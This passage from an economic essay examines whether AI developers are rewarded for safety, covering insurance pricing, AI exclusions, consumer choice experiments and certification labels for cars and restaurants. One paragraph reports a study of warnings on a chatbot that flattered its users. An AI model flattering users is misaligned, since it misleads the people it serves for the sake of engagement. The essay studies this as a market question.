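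The delay's possible cost is easier to estimate than its actual cost. In August, OpenAI's annualized revenue was just over $40 billion. If the shelved model would have added 1% to that, each month of delay lost OpenAI at least $33 million in sales, though it also saved the cost of supplying them. At 5%, the loss would have been five times as large. OpenAI also avoided any refunds, lost contracts and legal claims that an unreliable agent would have caused.

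The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. But OpenAI wrote that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases in general. A single missed release does little harm to a company whose current model is only weeks old. Repeated delays would do more harm, because each one gives rivals time to release a better model, and the customers in Ramp's data have switched their spending to better or cheaper models within a month or two.

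## Whether insurers charge less for safer AI

OpenAI probably prevented some accidents by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody can count accidents that didn't happen. Insurers still have to estimate how many accidents a safer model would prevent, because they set premiums in advance. If a safer model leads to fewer claims, its users should pay less for insurance, and they could spend part of the saving on the model.

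An insurer's price is roughly

premium = expected loss × (1 + loading)

The expected loss is the yearly chance of a loss multiplied by its size. The loading is the share the insurer adds to cover staff, profit and the reserves it must hold for bad years.

Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so an insurer that adds 40% for expenses and profit would charge a premium of $140,000. A safer model that halved the chance of a loss would also halve the premium, saving the company $70,000 a year. If the company spends $2 million a year on AI, that saving alone would justify paying at most 3.5% more for the safer model.

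Many companies would save much less than in the example, where the premium is 2.8% of the sum insured. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, puts typical premiums at 0.3% to 3% for policies that cover technology companies' mistakes, and at 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. At 0.3%, insuring $5 million costs $15,000 a year. Halving that premium would save $7,500, or less than 0.4% of the AI bill.

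The insurer also has to know which model is safer. Suppose it sees only a pass-or-fail certificate that both models hold, and half its customers use one model and half use the other. The average expected loss is then $75,000, so every customer pays a premium of $105,000 and nobody saves anything by choosing the safer model.

| How the company covers AI losses | Yearly cost with the ordinary model | Yearly cost with the safer model | Saving |
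|---|---|---|---|
| It has no cover and bears them itself | $100,000 on average | $50,000 on average | $50,000 |
| Insurance priced on measured risk | $140,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Insurance priced on a certificate that both models hold | $105,000 | $105,000 | $0 |
| A general policy whose price ignores AI | No extra charge | No extra charge | $0 |

Insurance can therefore weaken the reward for safety. A company without insurance gains $50,000 a year on average from using the safer model, and a policy with a flat price removes that gain. Economists call this *moral hazard*, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for their losses. To limit moral hazard, insurers usually make the customer pay part of any loss. If the company must pay the first $500,000, the safer model still saves it $5,000 a year on average, even at a flat price.

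### What AI insurers test and price

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sold its first policy on an AI model's performance in 2018. With its aiSure product, a developer guarantees its customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re covers their losses if the model falls short. The podcast Data Science Conversations uses the example of a 99.9% guarantee for preventing card fraud. Munich Re reviews how the developer builds and updates the model, then uses past results to estimate how often it will miss the target. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the model's quality and "performance stability determine the premium".

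This method can reward small improvements beyond a threshold. Suppose a developer guarantees that its model will catch 99% of fraudulent payments. A model that usually catches 99.8% will rarely fall below the guarantee, so it should cost less to insure than one that usually catches 99.2%. But the guarantee has to cover failures that the customer can measure and would lose money from. A bank will insure against missed fraud, but it has no reason to insure a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents.

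The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, insures AI agents and wrote the AIUC-1 standard for them. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was an early investor (Fortune, 2025). When AIUC launched, it said that audit results would affect the price and availability of cover, and that safer systems would get "better terms" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by the standard. Certification tests a system with more than 5,000 simulated attacks (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

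Before certifying a company, AIUC looks for gaps and helps the company fix them, and the whole process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Buyers see only whether the company passed, but AIUC also has the detailed test results and, as the insurer, can use them to set a price. It could therefore charge companies less for exceeding the certification standard, but it gave no figures when it promised better terms.

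AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and sells the insurance, so lenient testing would bring it more customers. Lenient testing would also bring more claims, which gives AIUC a reason to be strict to the extent that it bears those losses itself. That reason applies only to failures that lead to claims, and dangerous chemistry advice to a stranger would rarely lead to one.

Armilla AI sells policies for underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Chaucer, a Lloyd's underwriter, says the policies cover false outputs, gradual loss of accuracy and the cost of defending related lawsuits. In January, Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. It now also sells AI cover alongside a separate cyber policy, so that a claim for an AI agent's mistake doesn't use up the money available after a cyberattack.

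*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes several other insurers that have entered the market. Testudo began insuring large users of generative AI against lawsuits in January 2026, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but excludes those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, a group that includes most of the customers who might choose between two developers based on safety.

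| Insurer | What it covers | Highest limit | What better safety changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, with the insurer Mosaic | A model that misses an agreed performance target | 15 million euros or dollars | The price |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | $50 million | The price and eligibility, according to AIUC |
| Armilla AI, with Lloyd's underwriters | False outputs, lost accuracy, agents' mistakes | $25 million | – |
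| Beazley | AI risks, after questions about how the customer manages them | – | Eligibility |

*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) gives Mosaic's limit. CSIS gives AIUC's limit and describes Beazley's questions, which are a condition of getting coverage, much as a buyer's security questionnaire is a condition of making a sale.

### General policies that exclude AI

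Most businesses don't have a specialised AI policy. They rely on general insurance, which often covers AI losses only because nobody thought to exclude them. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in such policies, according to an AIUC report summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC has a stake in this estimate because it would benefit if businesses bought separate AI cover. A safer model saves customers with this "silent" cover nothing on insurance (last row of the first table).

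Insurers are now preparing to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

| Verisk form | What it removes from general liability cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
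| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the part that covers products and completed work |

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for other kinds of liability policy, barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of large insurers' requests, CSIS reports. These figures don't measure how many insurers use the exclusions. AIG secured the option but said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's AI exclusion forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer quoted in the same article expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers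 will hold back because a policy without AI cover is harder to sell.

An exclusion could make buyers care more about safety. It moves the company in the example from the last row of the first table to the top row, where the safer model saves it an average of $50,000 a year. The company also can't easily pass the loss back to the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, so a customer that spends $2 million a year on its models could recover at most $2 million of a $5 million loss.

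A small company that couldn't survive such a loss might pay more than $50,000 for the safer model. Or it might stop using AI for anything important, the outcome that worries CSIS. The exclusions apply no matter how careful a company is, so it can't regain coverage by choosing a safer model.

### Why a discount is hard to calculate

Insurers normally use past claims to learn which customers are safer, but AI claims are too recent and too varied for this. In the example, an insurer would need about 1,200 customers on each model for a year to expect 24 claims from one group and 12 from the other, a difference roughly large enough to distinguish from chance. The size of a loss is also hard to predict. CSIS lists AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

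Tests can partly replace claims data, but the product may change after the test. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the international Financial Stability Board, lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including a new model version, different safety settings, access to new tools and permission to make larger payments. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so a company that always used the latest one would have changed models twice during a one-year policy.

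AIUC also argues that testing the underlying model can't establish whether a business has its agent under control. An agent that runs on a safe model but can pay any invoice without approval may be riskier than a tightly restricted agent on a less safe model. Testing the whole system is sensible, but it rewards the model's developer less directly. A downstream firm gets the lower premium only if its whole system tests better. If limiting payments would have earned the same discount, the firm may keep most of the saving instead of passing it on to the developer.

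Insurers face a different problem when their customers share an AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the one in the example. If their losses are independent, about 20 will claim each year, and the insurer will rarely pay more than $150 million in a year. If they all use the same model and one defect affects them all at once, the average yearly loss can still be $100 million, but the insurer pays $5 billion in one year out of fifty. It would need almost 36 years of premiums, at $140 million a year, to cover that payout.

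A model can be safer for each customer and still be unattractive to insure because most of the insurer's other customers already use it. The insurer may respond by adding a higher loading to the premium or by excluding some losses. Chubb, for example, covers some AI incidents but excludes "widespread" ones, James reports in Tom's Hardware.

Some losses are too large for the market to insure even when they hit only one company. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer" would have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not either. AIUC's report includes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, 2,000 times AIUC's own highest coverage limit.

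These limits matter most for third-party safety. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, preventing $10 million of expected harm a year. If the developer has $300 million of cover, the insurer's expected payment falls by only $300,000, and with a 40% loading the premium falls by $420,000. The developer gets even that saving only if its policy covers the disaster, and Trout expects insurers to exclude chemical, biological and nuclear harms wherever the law lets them.

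### Discounts in cyber and car insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and insurers there have mostly treated security as a condition of cover. They often refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout explains that insurers struggle to price the rest of a company's security, so the premium depends heavily on things they can easily check, such as the company's size and industry. A company that goes well beyond the required controls may have fewer breaches without paying much less for insurance.

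CSIS describes a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced. Insurers may also have helped to fund criminals by paying ransoms. CSIS concludes that insurers "priced risk without disciplining it". Insurers adjusted prices across the market after losses rose during the pandemic, but a change that applies to every customer gives no single customer a reason to be safer than its rivals.

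Car insurance offers more encouraging evidence when insurers can watch what customers do. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30% safer still. The insurer could therefore use the discount both to find good drivers and to improve them. An AI insurer could do something similar by reading an agent's payment logs, since errors too small for a claim would appear there within weeks. (Insurance doesn't always make drivers safer. Trout also cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.)

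Safety equipment is less certain to earn a discount, even if it works. Crash-avoidance systems depend on cameras and sensors, which can be expensive to replace after a collision. If a system prevented 20% of claims but made the remaining ones 25% more expensive on average, the insurer would pay out as much as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Drivers would have fewer accidents, but the insurer would have no reason to cut the premium. AI safeguards could also leave premiums unchanged if they stop many small errors but few large ones, since a few large losses may account for most of what the insurer pays.

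The clearest case of an insurer that charges according to safety is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. It has few customers with very large policies, so detailed inspections are worth their cost, and it has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so no rival can undercut it there by skipping inspections. The leading AI developers are also few and large, but a business that buys $5 million of cover for its invoice agent is more like a buyer of cyber insurance.

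### Insurers as private regulators of AI

Supporters of regulation by insurance argue that insurers have their own money at stake and can revise their requirements at each renewal, much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Fire insurers set a precedent by founding the association whose model safety codes American states and cities still adopt. Trout, who works for AIUC but did the research without its funding, thinks insurers could do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and would mainly hurt people other than customers. An insurer that had to pay for damage exceeding the developer's assets would have a reason to demand better safeguards.

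Critics reply that insurers want to reduce claims, which doesn't always reduce harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped companies hide damaging information after a breach. This lowers the insurer's payouts but makes the next breach harder to prevent. Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. If one spends $10 million learning how to make agents safer, a rival that didn't pay for the research can insure the improved agents at a lower price. CSIS adds that insurers aren't accountable to voters and don't have to consider anyone else's losses.

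The largest developers may also avoid outside insurers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A discount from a captive only moves money within the same company, and the captive has little reason to question its owner's plans.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement that a few leading developers carry around $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes. Captives wouldn't count. Insurers told Trout that cover for a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and Trout expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The developers would then have to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own, or the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly. AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests a mutual for the most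 extreme risks, along with government support. For ordinary AI losses, AIUC thinks private limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data and standards.

At an annual premium of 8%, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year. A developer that halved its risk could save $80 million of that, a large sum for a safety programme. In the earlier OpenAI example, the saving would offset the revenue lost in more than two months of delay if the shelved model would have added 1% to revenue, but less than one month if it would have added 5%.

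Compulsory insurance would itself be a regulatory requirement, but unlike a disclosure rule, it could reward developers for being safer than regulation requires. The insurer would have to measure how much safer one developer is than another, and most of the people who know how to do that work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to a mutual insurer, and compares this to programmes in the nuclear industry. This would create a conflict of interest, because the engineers would be deciding how much their employers' rivals should pay.

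## What consumers will pay for safer AI

Consumers don't get lower insurance premiums for using a safer chatbot, so they decide only whether it is worth more money to them. Researchers can learn little about that decision from prices, because developers rarely sell the same consumer chatbot with and without a safeguard. Researchers therefore ask people to choose between hypothetical products.

### From choices to money

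In a *choice experiment*, each person sees two or more made-up products with different features and prices, picks one or none, and then repeats this with new combinations. The usual model gives each product a score, adding a weight for each attractive feature and subtracting a weight for each unit of price. The larger the gap between two products' scores, the larger the predicted share of people who choose the higher-scoring one. Dividing a feature's weight by the price weight gives the feature's value in money.

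*Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health* (2025) provides an example. Between December 2022 and February 2023, 957 patients at a hospital in the Chinese province of Hebei chose between imaginary health chatbots costing 0 to 20 yuan a month. Perfect accuracy had a weight of 0.940 and each yuan of price a weight of −0.095, so

value of perfect accuracy = 0.940 / 0.095 ≈ 9.9 yuan a month

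or about $1.40. At equal prices, these weights imply that 72% of people would pick the perfectly accurate chatbot over an identical one with the baseline accuracy, presumably 60%. If it cost 5 yuan more, 61% would still pick it, and at 9.9 yuan more, the group would split evenly. So a seller who charged the full "value" of accuracy would lose half of these buyers to the cheaper version.

In such surveys, people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do in shops. Nobody at the hospital had to pay the 9.9 yuan, and choosing the accurate chatbot may have felt like the responsible answer. Respondents are also told about features that a shopper might never notice, with a certainty that no real seller can offer. Hung, Kurz and colleagues (2025) add that people who don't know the market price may infer it from the experiment, so the researchers' choice of prices can influence the answer.

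One remedy is to use real money. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI models and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one model at random. Anyone who had bid at least what the subscription cost to provide bought it at that cost, and everyone else paid nothing and got no access. Under this rule, your best bid is exactly what the subscription is worth to you. If it is worth £3, a bid of £1 would lose you a subscription that costs £2, and a bid of £5 could leave you paying £4.

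*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of bidding for a privacy label. Its 610 participants could earn 15 extra coins by letting an AI use their personal data to choose products for them. In some groups, the data had a 30% chance of leaking to a pricing algorithm, which would cost the participant 30 coins. Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. For someone who uses the AI and cares only about money, the label is worth the expected loss of 9 coins. Participants who had used the AI and knew the odds bid an average of 17.3 coins, more than the 15 coins gained by using it.

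This is better evidence of demand for data protection than an answer to a hypothetical question, but 15 coins were worth only 30 cents. The label was also perfect and the loss was immediate, while a real certificate guarantees less and a real leak may take years to cause harm.

The experiment also suggests that safety could benefit developers by attracting customers, even if it doesn't let them charge more. When people knew that the risk of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, use fell to 34% among those whose age, gender and income might leak. Use stayed at 56% in a comparison group that faced the same uncertain loss from a lottery. A developer that could credibly state its risk might therefore gain users even if the risk was no lower than its rivals'.

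### The price of keeping humans out

The most detailed recent estimates for ordinary chatbots come from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could decline both. The table compares the results with those from Hebei.

| Feature | Where | Value per month |
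|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | US | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | US | $6.46 |
| No use of conversations to train the model | US | $2.97 |
| Very practical information | China | 11.5 yuan ($1.62) |
| Perfect accuracy | China | 9.9 yuan ($1.40) |
| Very easy to understand | China | 9.6 yuan ($1.35) |
| No collection of background information | China | No significant effect |

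In the Chinese study, accuracy comes closest to safety that protects the buyer, since a wrong answer about an infection can hurt the person who asked. The women valued it about as highly as clear writing. In the American study, the values rose with the sensitivity of the task. Avoiding human review was worth $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive.

The American figures are probably too high. Zou left out the choices in which people rejected both plans, so the values describe only people who would take some plan. The figures also look odd beside a survey in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), which asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for between $1 and $500. In March 2026, half would have accepted about $11. A typical user can hardly value one privacy guarantee as much as all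 AI tools combined. Zou's ranking of the features is easier to trust than the dollar amounts.

That ranking is a problem for third-party safety. To catch someone planning a poisoning, a developer may need a person to read the suspicious conversations, and these users would pay most to avoid human review. They might object less if staff read only conversations flagged by a filter, but Zou's plans didn't include that option. Automatic monitoring of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic announced for business customers this summer would avoid much of the conflict.

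Other experiments were less precise. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) found that the more than 1,000 Germans they studied liked AI that could explain itself, but that small costs were enough to offset the appeal. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, tested five uses of chatbots on 1,989 Americans: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Demand depended most on what the chatbot was for. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand, but the way people interacted with the chatbot did not. Making the chatbot free raised interest sharply, though less so for friendship and romance.

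Two registered experiments could add to this evidence, but neither has posted results. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned to survey about 5,000 Americans, varying the provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fee. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, planned to recruit 2,310 students in six European countries and included both accuracy and privacy, so their results should show which attribute students would pay more for.

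The theory predicts that most people would pay little or nothing extra for a chatbot that refuses to help with nerve agents, and would want a discount if it also refused to help with chemistry homework. These experiments can't test that prediction because none of them includes a misuse safeguard.

### Do safety labels raise the price?

The closest test of certified safety is *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), in which 100 people saw advertisements for imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. The label was based on the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Better ratings on the label increased people's trust, their intention to use the product and how much they thought it was worth. They didn't improve people's opinion of the brand, so a developer might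 have to earn these benefits separately for each product.

People rated products with no label about the same as products with a middling one. This differs from Lizzeri's model of certification, in which buyers assume the worst about unlabelled products. If real buyers assume that an unlabelled chatbot is average, a developer with a poor product can hide this by declining the label. The safest developer still gains from a top grade, but only relative to a middling one.

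In an earlier experiment, Pfeuffer (2025, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*) asked 102 people how much more they would pay for the better of two data-security grades. Participants said they would accept a larger price increase when the grades were further apart. But asking "how much more" encourages people to name an amount above zero, and participants didn't have to give up anything else to get the better grade.

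Evidence on labels in general is mixed. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels mattered more to people when the stakes were high, but *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI certification labels had no effect.

Bad news about a product may not hurt sales much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that flattered its users, in an experiment with 2,610 people. The warning with the largest effect reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 44th percentile. People who saw the warnings felt as understood and cared for as those who didn't. A developer that removed the flattery might therefore win few customers from a rival that kept it.

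### Who pays for AI at all

Most consumers use AI without paying for it, so developers have few subscriptions to which they could add a safety premium. heise online's *Survey* reports figures from Bitkom, a German industry association. Only 13% of respondents paid for an AI application, up from 8% a year earlier, and 49% rejected the idea of paying. Those who paid spent an average of €20 a month. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' American survey, about a quarter of AI users had a paid plan.

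Some users value AI far more than they pay for it. The average American user in that survey would have had to be paid $124.50 to go without AI for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The average is far above the typical user's $11 because a minority value AI very highly, and 12% turned down even $500. These are amounts for giving up AI, and people usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The survey asked about all AI tools together, so it can't show whether anyone would pay more for a safer one.

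Zou's data make it possible to compare paying customers with the grades that developers received in the July AI Safety Index.

| Chatbot | Developer's safety grade | Share of people who use it as their main chatbot | Share of its users with a paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | C+ | 7.0% | 34% |
| ChatGPT | C | 58.2% | 32% |
| Gemini | C | 25.4% | 18% |
| Grok | F | 1.8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.6% | 20% |

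The developers with better safety grades have nearly all the users, but they are also better known and make more capable models. A developer's grade is a poor predictor of whether its users pay. Grok and DeepSeek, whose developers each got an F, have slightly higher shares of paying users than Gemini.

Trust doesn't bring market share by itself either. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet about eight times as many people use ChatGPT as their main platform. Using a product may also lead people to trust it. Of the people who had used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. The consultancy Deloitte found that people who trust their technology vendors spend more, but this correlation doesn't show that trust increases spending. People may come to trust what they already use a lot, and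 richer customers may both spend more and have better experiences.

Many more people worry about AI than pay to reduce the risk. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, found a similar gap between concern and behaviour among 300 American ChatGPT users. Ignorance may explain part of the gap, since about 60% of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their chatbot trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as deleting their history. Knowing was associated with a larger difference in tool use than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale.

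In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 American users and found that frequent chatbot users thought harmful outputs less likely than other users did. Regular users also valued AI the most in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey. The people willing to spend the most on a chatbot may therefore see the least need for a safer one. Tolsdorf and colleagues left malicious use out of their questionnaire because individual users don't observe it, which is also why few would think to pay for protection against it.

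### Companions and looser limits

Some people want a chatbot to be a friend or a partner, and a limit on intimate conversation may remove part of what they want from it. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* describes a May 2026 survey of American internet users. Of those with an AI companion, 67% had used it for advice on health and lifestyle and 41% for advice on money. Mistakes on these subjects hurt the user, so companion users have as much reason as anyone to want safety that protects the buyer.

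These users are hard to count. Shimabukuro (2026) warns against relying on the survey's finding that 27% of people have AI companions, because the survey doesn't separate out those who use them only for amusement. People may also understate their use. Shimabukuro cites Stanford research on users of Character.AI, a companion service. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but more than 80% of the conversations users donated involved seeking emotional or social support.

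Stigma could explain some of this. Romance attracted the least interest of the five uses Ash and colleagues tested, but people believed others were more interested in it than they said they were themselves. If embarrassment hides demand for companions, it probably also hides demand for chatbots with fewer limits, so surveys would overstate support for safeguards. But having a companion doesn't show how much someone would pay to loosen its limits. A fair test would privately offer people the same companion with strict and loose limits at different prices.

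### Parents who buy for their children

Parents who buy a chatbot for a child don't have to put up with its safeguards themselves. That should make protection easier to sell, although the child may be able to open a free chatbot with fewer limits. No published experiment appears to measure how much people would pay for parental controls or other protections for children. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) summarises the closest evidence, a study of about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the US, Canada and the UK.

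The parents said how much they would pay for three months of an unrestricted premium AI tool for schoolwork if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers were using AI. The average rose by $1.83 for each ten-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use. From the lowest scenario to the highest, it rose by about $11, or more than 60%, which implies an average of no more than about $18, or $6 a month, in the lowest scenario.

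Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* describes how some parents read about an experiment in which giving high-school students access to GPT for learning lowered their scores by nearly 20% when they were later tested without AI. These parents became much more likely to think that AI could harm their children's abilities, but they would pay almost exactly as much for it as before. Among them, 57% supported school-wide rules or bans, compared with 44% of the other parents.

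The study shows that worrying about AI doesn't always change what parents will pay for it. It doesn't show that they would refuse to pay for a safer product, such as a tutor that gives hints instead of answers, because it didn't offer one. If only one parent gives up AI, their child may fall behind classmates who keep using it, whereas a school rule applies to everyone. Developers can expect little revenue from such parents for extra safety, though these parents might support a law that required it of every chatbot.

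## What certified safety earns in other markets

Few AI buyers have seen a safety grade next to a price, so nobody has measured what one is worth. Buyers of cars, restaurant meals, home electronics and coffee have seen similar labels for years, and researchers have compared those labels with sales records. In each market, the products already met a legal minimum, and a label showed which ones exceeded it.

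| Product | What the law requires | Label for doing more | Whom the extra mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the US | Federal crash standards | Government stars and an insurers' award | People in the car |
| Cars in Europe | EU vehicle safety rules | Euro NCAP stars | People in the car, pedestrians and cyclists |
| Restaurants in Los Angeles | Hygiene good enough to avoid closure | A, B or C card in the window | Diners |
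| Connected devices in Singapore | Level 1 security for home routers | Levels 1 to 4 | Owners, and people whom hijacked devices attack |
| Coffee in the US | Ordinary food law | Fair Trade label | Farmers abroad |

### An award for safer cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959, crashes new cars and names the best performers "Top Safety Picks". Cars that do well in crash tests may also be better built in other ways, so comparing the sales of winners and losers would reveal little about the effect of the award itself. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, address this problem by using changes in the institute's criteria. In 2018, for example, one of its eight tests didn't count towards the award, but in 2019 a winner needed at least an "acceptable" result on it. A car could therefore qualify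 in one year and fail in the next with identical test results.

Duong and Scott estimate that the award raises a model's sales by about 11%, based on new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. They find no significant effect when they judge each car by the criteria of earlier years, which suggests that buyers respond to the current award rather than to the crash results behind it. A similar calculation with the government's star ratings gives a similar answer. Some of the 11% probably comes from advertising, since makers and dealers promote winning models.

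The study doesn't measure a price premium for safety. Makers publish their list prices before the institute announces its awards, so most of the reward should come from extra sales. Those sales can still pay for some engineering. If a maker sells 50,000 of a model each year at a profit of $2,000 a car, an award brings in 5,500 more buyers, and the maker gains as long as winning adds less than about $198 to the cost of each car.

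The gain shrinks as rivals win the award too. In models like Duong and Scott's, an award makes a car more attractive relative to the others on sale, so it can't raise everybody's sales. The next table applies their 11% to a market where total car sales stay the same.

| Share of the market that wins the award | Change in a winner's sales | Change in the sales of a model without it |
|---|---|---|
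| One small model | +11% | 0% |
| Half | +5% | −5% |
| 90% | +1% | −9% |

Once nearly every car has the safety award, it earns a carmaker almost nothing, but losing it would be expensive. The label then works much like a requirement that vendors must meet before a company will consider buying from them.

Graders can restore the difference by making the test harder. The insurers' institute revises its criteria every year, usually to make them stricter. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, introduced tougher star ratings for 2011 models, but top marks seem to have become common again. Informed for Life's undated consumer page, *Why NHTSA's 5-Star Ratings*, says 73% of cars have four or five stars.

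Carmakers may also design for the safety test rather than for typical crashes. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* points out that the government's main frontal test takes place at 35 miles an hour, while about 98% of frontal crashes in the US happen at lower speeds. Because the star ratings appear on the window sticker, carmakers have a reason to design for an unusually severe crash. An earlier simulation cited in the paper suggests that a slower test could reduce serious injuries.

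Award-winning car models seem to be safer. Duong and Scott find fewer deaths in two-car collisions among these models, after trying to adjust for how people drive them. But their estimated reduction, 0.18 percentage points, is larger than the average risk of 0.11%, which is impossible if taken literally. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that these models are safer than of how much safer they are.

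### People outside the car

A heavier car protects its occupants better but puts other people at more risk. In Duong and Scott's data, adding 1,000 pounds to the other car in a collision raises the risk of a death in yours by about 31% of the average risk. Both American rating programmes leave weight out of their ratings, since their frontal tests simulate a crash between two cars of the same weight. A buyer who wanted a complete measure of their own safety would want the ratings to include weight.

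If the award counted a car's weight, it would be more accurate for the buyer but would make the roads more dangerous. The study calculates that buyers would choose heavier cars, which would make everyone else's car less safe and push the next buyers towards even heavier ones. For every 100 pounds that the average car on the road gained, buyers would add about 7 pounds to their own. The immediate cost to other people could reach $215 million in traffic deaths.

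AI labels could have the same problem. Claude Fable 5 would have received a lower privacy grade because it retained data for 30 days, and that grade would have steered customers towards models that were worse at detecting attacks on other people.

Since 2009, Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-test programme, has counted protection for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users towards the same star rating as protection for adults and children in the car. A carmaker that wants five stars for its customers' sake must therefore also do something to protect the people its cars might hit. The American star ratings still have no pedestrian score, though Informed for Life lists one as planned for 2027.

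Buyers see a single star rating, so it's hard to tell how much they value the pedestrian part. Smy reports in *Safety tech not making new cars too expensive says Euro NCAP* that some brands choose not to pursue five stars, which limits what the combined rating can achieve. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, said it was "naïve" to assume that a marketing department will put a feature on a car because it adds safety.

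### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while a restaurant below 70 got a card with its score. The legal minimum was much lower, as inspectors closed a restaurant after two scores in a row below 60, or for a severe problem such as an infestation.

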